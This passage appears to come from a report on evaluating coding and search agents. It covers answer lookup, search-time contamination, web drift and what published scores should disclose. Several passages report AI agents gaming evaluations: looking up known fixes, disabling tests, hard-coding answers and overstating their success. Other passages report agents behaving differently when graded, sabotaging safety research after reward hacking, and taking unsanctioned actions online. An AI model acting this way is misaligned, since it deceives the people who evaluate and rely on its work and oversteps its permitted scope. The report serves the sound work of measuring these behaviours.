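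The score rose quickly on this benchmark but didn't rise on others, so the model had very likely learned to find answers rather than to code better. It's unclear how it learned this, because Adams and colleagues don't say whether its training tasks leaked their fixes as the benchmark did. The model could also have become more persistent by training on tasks that didn't leak, then discovered the leak during the test.

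Rogero cites more direct evidence from the Qwen team, which compared a model's SWE-bench Verified scores throughout training with and without a block on cheating. When the team blocked certain GitHub commands, agents tried others.

Models might pick up the habit of looking up fixes from supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn by imitating examples, as well as from reinforcement learning. Wang (2026), at the University of Michigan, used a small environment in which a model can either solve a maths problem or tamper with the test that checks it. Models learned to tamper from supervised fine-tuning even when only a small fraction of the examples contained tampering. Looking up a fix is different from tampering with a test, but if it spreads in the same way, a developer with perfectly clean sandboxes could still pass the habit to its own model by training on another model's trajectories.

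### Whether the habit carries over into ordinary work

If a model searches for answers only when a task looks like a test, a benchmark exaggerates how often users will see it do so. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026) makes roughly this argument in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in METR's tests that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score, yet nostalgebraist uses it almost daily and has never clearly seen it cheat. Much of that use is discussion of software design, where there is no answer key to find, but nostalgebraist saw no clear cheating when asking it to write code either.

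Readers of the post disagreed. One said they had left agents to work until a few hundred tests passed, then found that the agents had disabled some tests and hard-coded the expected answers for others. That reader suspects the length of the run matters more than whether it looks like a test. Benchmark runs are long and nobody steps in, while in most everyday sessions users often correct the agent. If the reader is right, people who leave agents running overnight should expect behaviour closer to the benchmark's. Nobody has separated the two explanations, and nostalgebraist presents the idea as something to test.

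Studies of larger samples of real work don't measure lookup. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for two other kinds of misconduct. In the public SWE-chat sessions, agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% and seriously weakened checks on their work in 1.9%. These figures count only severe cases, so they can't be compared with the NVIDIA attempt rates, but they do show that agents take some shortcuts outside benchmarks.

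Evidence also conflicts on whether a model that learns to cheat becomes less trustworthy in general. Rogero reports that when Anthropic's models learned to cheat in training, they also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports no such effect in a similar experiment with Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. Searching for a published fix is therefore weak evidence that a model will misbehave in other ways.

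The habit can still cause trouble. On a private bug there is no fix to find, so the search wastes time and money. Gui points out that searching the whole machine is harmless in a sealed sandbox, but on a developer's own computer it would reach personal files, other projects and passwords. Many harnesses ask the user before an agent leaves its working folder, but that protects only users who read the request before approving it. Closed tests are well suited to measuring this risk, because an evaluator can count every attempt to look outside the project without any of them raising the score.

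## Whether open-web results can be repeated and compared

An agent tested in a closed sandbox starts from the same files every time, but one that searches the live web may find different pages a month later. Its score can therefore change even if the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Outsiders then struggle to check the result, and readers can't safely compare scores from different dates.

### How much the web changes

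*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use online services, measured this change by repeating recorded requests to those services. Of the 938 requests that completed, only 33% gave the same result as before. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different. Services for software developers gave the same result 90% of the time, because their content has version numbers and people rarely rewrite it. Scholarly and government sources that rank search results did so only 19–25% of the time. A coding agent relies on both kinds of service. A file at a fixed commit will be the same next year, but a search for an error message may return different pages.

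Changes to the web can lower the score of saved answers without lowering agents' scores on new runs. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a bag within a budget, and checked their answers against the live pages they cited. When one saved set of answers was regraded, its mean score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. But when three agents repeated the tasks 30 days apart, their scores showed no systematic decline, because they could still find current answers. SWE-bench grades patches with stored tests, so a saved patch doesn't become out of date in this way. The live web affects the score only by changing which patch the agent writes.

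Two evaluators who test the same agent on the same day can also see different pages. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists location and temporary changes on websites' servers among the factors that confound comparisons. *TimeWarp* (2026) cites anti-bot measures such as CAPTCHAs and predicts that they will become more restrictive.

### What the Scale AI study measured

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of agents finding benchmark answers while searching, used question-answering tests rather than coding tasks. It tested three Perplexity search agents on questions from SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions.

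Copies of Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA were on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access to their files and included a marker string so that AI developers could keep the questions out of training data. Other users had uploaded open copies, some with the marker removed. The Scale AI team counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the test's name in its address. That happened for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA.

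The team then blocked Hugging Face and asked the contaminated questions again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percentage points, the unit implied by the paper's chart, which plots the difference in accuracy. Because those questions make up only 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, the drop lowers the total score by about half a point. NIST reported that blocking the site "decreased model's performance by about 15%" without saying that the figure covered only contaminated questions, which makes the effect on the total score look about thirty times larger than it was.

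The conference abstract of *Search-Time Data Contamination* also reports a difference of up to 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure compares contaminated questions with uncontaminated ones, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. The 15% figure is better evidence of how much the leak raised scores, because it compares the same questions with and without access to Hugging Face.

Half a point is small next to the 9 to 14 points that some coding agents lost when evaluators blocked access to the known fix. But the study counted only answers found on Hugging Face, and that count depended on the search tool. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, an update to a search tool could change an agent's score even if the model stayed the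 same.

### Why newer models may get an easier test

The fix for a SWE-bench task is public from the start, but it becomes easier to find as people copy the dataset, discuss the tasks and publish agents' successful runs. Han and colleagues found signs that helpful pages also accumulate online for question-answering tests. When they limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search. Later pages had therefore helped, although some may have been legitimate sources rather than leaked answers.

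Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for the same problem in six medical tests. They report more leakage from older tests, which websites have had longer to copy. Their main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, retrieved the answers to 24% of the questions in a test from 2022 but under 1% in one from 2025. But for MedQA, from 2021, it retrieved the answers to 2.7% of the questions, slightly less than for a second test from 2025. A test's popularity on exam-preparation sites may matter more than its age.

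The choice of agent may matter even more. In a sample of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them.

This build-up can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose an older and a newer model could each fix 70% of new bugs with honest web use. The older model took the test in 2024 and found published fixes for another 5% of the tasks. The newer one took it in 2026, when copies were easier to find, and found fixes for another 12%. Their published scores are 75% and 82%, although neither is better at fixing new bugs. Removing copies can have the opposite effect. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or restricted, so a later agent might find fewer answers, and they warn that this could make their own study hard to repeat.

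Running both models on the same day removes this bias if the older model is still available, but it doesn't remove differences in how readily each model looks up answers. None of these studies ran the same coding agent on SWE-bench twice, months apart, with web access, so how much coding scores drift is unknown.

### Why a date filter isn't enough

An evaluator could try to keep the web constant by limiting searches to pages from before the fix. Researchers who test AI forecasting already do something similar. They ask a model to predict an event whose outcome is known, and use a search engine's date filter to hide later pages.

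In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked about 390 such questions, with roughly 100 pages for each. With Google's date filter, an AI judge found at least one page with a major leak for 71% of the questions, and at least one that gave away the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

Some leaks came from updated pages, such as a missile database first published in 2017 that included launches up to 2023. Others came from the material around a page, such as a link about a December 2023 missile launch that appeared beside a 2016 article. Some pages gave the wrong date for their last update. A page could also leak information through what it left out, such as a timeline of a conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

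These leaks made the forecasts much more accurate. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that had major leaks. The result only shows how much a leak helps when there is one, because all 93 questions in this comparison had at least one page that revealed the answer.

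Coding has close equivalents, such as a manual that developers updated along with the fix, or an issue page that now links to the merged change. Old bugs, such as Cursor's `jq` bug from 2019, are probably the worst affected. In the forecasting study, 46% of the pages that Google returned for 2021 cut-off dates contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

An unchanged page can still leak information about later events through its rank in search results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, that prominently displayed articles about conflict in the Middle East. The date became associated with the Israel-Hamas conflict only in 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit returned mostly ordinary results. Similarly, a search engine might rank an old forum post about a Django function first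 because people linked to it after the fix.

Stricter filtering reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. After *OracleProto* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, added its own leakage filter, 1.37% of 10,000 sampled search results still stated a later fact. At that rate, an agent that reads 100 results would encounter one or two leaks on average.

### Searching a stored copy of the web

Another remedy is to store pages and let agents search only those. RetroSearch, built by the forecasting company FutureSearch, returns pages saved before the outcome being forecast was known. According to El Lahib and colleagues, it still ranks the pages with live Google searches, so their text stays the same but their order can change. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) keeps both constant by running its own search engine over stored collections of web pages.

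Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, converted BrowseComp, a live-web test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find, into a test with its own collection of 100,195 documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search for pages that supported every part. People then checked the pages and looked for missing ones. The team also added misleading pages by splitting each question into simpler searches and saving the results.

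Only 830 of the questions remained. The team dropped some because o3 found no evidence or cited pages that the team couldn't download, and others because the annotators couldn't find enough support. The work took 14 students more than 400 hours. The dropped questions may include some of the hardest.

With the documents fixed, the researchers could measure how much the search engine affects scores. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer engine that matches by meaning. Claude Opus 4 rose from 15.5% to 36.1% with the same change. To repeat a result, another evaluator therefore needs the same search engine as well as the stored pages. A live-web score can also move by many points if a provider improves its search.

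A document collection built around a benchmark's questions also differs from the web, where most pages are irrelevant to the task. *CORE* (2026), which tests a search method, reduces this problem by also running the BrowseComp-Plus questions on 553 million documents that others had collected for a different purpose.

### What a stored web for coding would need

OWE-Bench uses one dated copy of the web for its engineering tasks, which is enough because all of them were new. SWE-bench's fixes appeared on many days, so each task would need its own cut-off date. An evaluator could keep dated versions of each page and show the agent the last version from before the fix.

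The store would need documentation for the library versions in each sandbox. It should also include pages about other versions, because agents sometimes apply advice meant for the wrong one, as in the behave-django run. It would also need related projects' code and a package index without later releases. Code from a given date is easy to recover with Git. Discussions are harder to recover, because people later edit their comments and add links to the fix, and a web archive may not have saved the page at the right time.

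All network requests from the sandbox, including those made by `pip`, `curl` and `git clone`, would have to go to this store. An evaluator can redirect those commands but can't redirect a search tool that runs on the model provider's servers, so they would have to replace it. The agent would then use a different search tool from the one its users have, which defeats part of the purpose of opening the network.

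A stored copy of the web would also become less useful for testing search as it ages. A model trained after the copy was made may have already learned much of its content, so searching the copy would help the model less than searching the live web helps users.

### Closed tests change too

Even when the agent has no network access, other parts of the test can change over time. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 32 tasks download dependencies from third-party servers during grading. If one of those packages changes or disappears, a patch that once passed could later fail. The grader also downloads a Go module that is missing from one sandbox's stored packages. The OpenCode harness already failed to install on sandboxes that used Debian 11, because that system's package sources had reached their end of life.

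A test that contacts an outside website can fail when the site is down, even if the patch is good. This is one reason to leave out tasks with such tests, as Epoch AI did with some of SWE-bench Verified.

Time limits can also make a closed-book score depend on outside conditions. V2 allows 50 minutes per task, and 78 of Gemini's 642 runs reached the limit, although 65 of those still passed. Slower responses from the provider's servers could push more runs over the limit. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues found in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (2026) that removing the time and memory limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by roughly 5% to 10%. Published Qwen scores come from runs without those limits, while other developers kept them.

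Even grading the same run twice can give different results. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a second grading of saved runs from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Scores changed by -7 to +2.5 points on airline tasks and fell by as much as 82 points on telecom tasks. The second grading either applied new criteria or rebuilt the test environment without the tools the simulated customer needed.

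Evaluators can repair most of these faults by storing the missing packages and keeping the grading software unchanged, but they can't do the same for the live web. Outsiders can also come close to many published coding scores. Gupta and colleagues ran each model five times in their own harness and compared the results with 66 published scores. They matched 44 within the margin of error, exceeded 17 and fell short of five. Four of those five were on the original SWE-Bench Pro, whose public sandboxes contained later commits, so those published scores may have been too high.

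### What a published score should state

Two scores can also disagree because evaluators ran the same benchmark under different conditions. CAISI had no documented standard to follow and ran SWE-bench Verified online, while others ran it offline. This probably had little effect on CAISI's scores, since it confirmed only two successful lookups. For Opus 4.8, a similar mismatch could change the score by several points, enough to change the ranking of models with close scores.

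CAISI wants benchmark makers to document whether agents should have internet access and which rules belong in the prompt. Other researchers could then propose changes when they find a loophole. V2 already describes network access separately for set-up, the agent's run and grading. *VistaHop* (2026), a test of visual web research, records the provider, time, queries and ranked results of live searches, and how it stores the results for reuse.

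A published coding score should state:

- when the runs took place and from which country
- what the sandbox could reach during set-up, the agent's run and grading
- whether the model provider's own search and page-fetching tools were on
- which addresses the evaluator blocked or permitted, and whether later commits were in the sandbox
- the exact wording of any rule against looking up answers
- how the evaluator checked for violations and scored the runs that broke the rule
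- the date of the copy and the search engine, if agents searched a stored web

Evaluators need to record what agents send as well as what they read. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (*Incident Report*, 2026).

Han and colleagues warn that published records can leak answers, but they released their complete logs so that others could audit the results. CAISI suggests sharing records for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. This is a sensible compromise for an open-web test because outsiders can see how the agents used the web without getting the answer to every task.
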